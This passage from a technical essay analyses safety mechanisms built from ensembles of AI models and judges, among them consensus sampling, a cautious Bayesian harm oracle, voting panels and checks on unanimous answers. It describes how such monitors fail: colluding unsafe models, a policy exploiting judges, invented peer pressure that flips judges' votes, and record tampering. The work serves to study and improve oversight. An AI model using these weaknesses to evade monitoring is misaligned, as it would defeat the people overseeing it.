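*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. After R rejections, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs that came closest to release. For each, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the output with the largest sum. This is meant to recover good outputs that unsafe models gave a very low probability.

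The paper assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and bounds the risk by

R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the fallback returns an unsafe output. The second term becomes negligible if R is large compared with 1/Z. When the safe models barely overlap, it stays large for any practical R. In the second example above, (1 − Z)^R is still 0.73 after five rounds.

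The fallback can also favor the output to which a malicious model assigns the highest probability. In the first example, with one unsafe model out of three, the sum is the highest probability any model gives, which is 0.60 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.90 for U. The fallback therefore picks U whenever it is one of the two finalists. This happens in about a quarter of the cases that reach the fallback, if repeated drafts count separately. With R = 5, the chance of an unsafe output rises from 2.1% to 3.3%. With R = 1, the fallback always returns the only draft, so the method is no safer than picking a model at random.

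In the paper's experiments, the safe models' probabilities came from Qwen models' answers on safety tests, and the researchers simulated unsafe models by altering those probabilities. The table shows where the final answer came from, in percent. The shares for unsafe models are 100 minus the published figures.

| Setting | Original: safe model | Original: abstains | Original: unsafe model | New: safe model | New: unsafe model |
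|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4 | 71.8 | 7.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half unsafe | 15.8 | 72.5 | 11.7 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 | 83.0 | 15.6 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

The paper describes the result as a fivefold increase in safety because its "safe rate" counts an abstention as a failure. The new method answered far more often, and a larger share of its answers came from safe models, but it also returned an unsafe model's answer 1.6 to 2.2 times as often per prompt. Which method is better depends on whether the developer can send a prompt elsewhere after an abstention. If a human or a simpler trusted system can take over, abstaining is safer.

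### Blocking on the worst plausible prediction

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) extend the one-flag rule to every theory that still fits the evidence. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, a vote can approve a harmful action. Following the member who predicts the most harm avoids this, because if one prediction is correct, the true risk can't exceed the highest prediction.

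Some members' theories fit the data badly, and if every theory could block actions, the one that predicts the most harm would block everything. The rule ranks theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories. It then blocks an action if any remaining theory predicts a risk of harm above a limit C.

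For example, suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 40%. The weighted average is 5.2%, so an averaging rule with C at 10% would allow the action. With α = 0.2, the cautious rule drops the third theory, because its 10% is less than a fifth of the three theories' combined 100%, so it also allows the action. With α = 0.05, it keeps the third theory and blocks the action. Lowering α can only add theories, so the rule can only become safer and more restrictive.

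Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk prediction among the theories the rule keeps is at least the true risk at every step. This holds if α is below δ times the true theory's initial probability. The proof doesn't require independent data, so it still applies when an agent's own actions change what it observes. But the true theory must be among the candidates from the start. If every candidate misses the same risk, the highest prediction is too low and the guarantee fails.

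One test of the rule used 1,024 candidate theories and an agent that chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the run. With α near 0, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

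The guarantee applies only at the restrictive end of α's range. Because all 1,024 theories start out equally probable, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. The limit C also has to be much stricter than it would for a single action, because risk accumulates. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could reduce it by demonstrating harmless behavior.

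Keeping several theories can still help with an ambiguity like the one between the coin and the wall in CoinRun. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. A small enough α keeps both theories, so if tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the rule can block even the first attempt to tamper. Averaging the theories might allow the attempt, depending on how much weight the first theory has.

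### Different methods, the same question

One proposed compromise is to vary how the judges work but give them all the same question and scale, so that any disagreement concerns the output. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system of this kind for finding harmful posts on German social media. The system takes the majority of nine votes from three groups of differently trained models. Two groups choose among all the labels, while the third chooses only among the rarer ones and so never gives the most common label.

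The third group, the specialists, always votes against the common label, but it can change the result only when the other two groups split, because those two have enough votes to win when they agree on that label. An analysis of the votes on the test set confirmed this. The design limits false alarms from the specialists, but it also prevents them from correcting an error that the other two groups share. It suits a task where the other two groups split more often than they share an error.

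The policy that learned to exploit four judges with the same yes-or-no question suggests that sharing a question carries a risk. Sharing more than the question is worse. Hu and Qu showed their models each item a second time, with a message in which six invented colleagues gave the wrong answer. On harmless items, the average model's false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%, and the panel flagged every item. When the invented colleagues abstained, the average model's rate was 56.5% and the panel's was 43.0%.

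The panel failed because four of its six models, a majority, followed such a message nearly every time it urged them to flag. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would also have flagged everything, so the failure was not due to the members' errors becoming more correlated. The models switched to "unsafe" in 75% of cases when told to, but to "safe" in only 17%, so pressure toward "safe" raised the share of harmful items the panel missed only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

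Hu and Qu suggest keeping each model's context separate, or giving less weight to votes that change after a shared message. They did not test either as a complete design, but their first round gives an idea of the benefit. When the models judged alone in that round, the panel flagged 21.6% of harmless items instead of all of them.

### Disagreement only where it is needed

Another compromise is to train members to differ only on unfamiliar inputs, as D-BAT does. D-BAT was tested on image classifiers, so it is unclear whether it would work for AI judges.

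A developer can get part of the same benefit by changing the rule instead of the judges. Suppose a separate detector marks 10,000 of the million outputs in the first example as unfamiliar, and these include half of the 1,000 harmful ones. The panel blocks an unfamiliar output if any judge flags it, and blocks other outputs only if a majority of judges flag them. If the judges are as accurate on unfamiliar outputs as on familiar ones, the panel misses about 15 harmful outputs instead of 28, and false alarms rise only from 7,200 to 8,500.

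The assumption about accuracy is optimistic, since judges probably make more mistakes on unfamiliar outputs and are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. The calculation also depends on unfamiliar outputs being harmful far more often than others (5% against 0.05%). If harm were equally common in both groups, the stricter rule would raise as many extra false alarms but prevent hardly any misses.

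### An external check on agreement

The remaining compromise is to accept that members will share some errors and to look for those errors without relying on the panel's own votes. Randomly checking the outputs that the judges pass is inefficient when harm is rare. Under the one-flag rule with a shared blind spot, the judges pass 857,000 outputs, of which about 50 are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read about 17,000 to find one. Testing the panel on 200 outputs already known to be harmful would reveal about ten that every judge misses, provided the test set includes the kind of harm in the blind spot.

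Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested a check that runs automatically on unanimous answers. They sampled eight answers to each medical question from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the ensemble members differed only through random sampling. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 746 first votes were unanimous, and 100 of those (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

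When a vote is unanimous, the model writes search queries meant to contradict the answer, and the system uses them to retrieve medical documents. The model then answers eight more times with those documents in its context. This changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The check therefore adds information that the votes did not contain, but it leaves most wrong answers unchanged. Although the documents come from outside the model, the same model that made the mistake writes the queries and interprets the results.

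Wang and colleagues combine this signal with a measure of whether the eight explanations support each other, and abstain when the combined score is low. They set the threshold using questions with known answers, testing whether the error rate among the questions answered is reliably below 15%. The rule answered 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. If those rates held for the 746 unanimous votes, the rule would avoid about 63 of the 100 errors and withhold about 270 correct answers.

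Answering every unanimous question would also have met the 15% target, with an error rate of 13.4%. The rule therefore abstains partly because a small sample makes it hard to show that the error rate is below the target. If the true error rate were 15%, a developer would still see nine or fewer errors in 100 answers about 6% of the time, but 27 or fewer in 300 answers only about 0.1% of the time. With more calibration data from the same field, the rule answered nine in ten of the unanimous questions.

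The guarantee also assumes that later questions resemble the calibration questions. A developer who used such a rule on a policy during training would therefore have to collect new labels and recalibrate as the policy's outputs changed.
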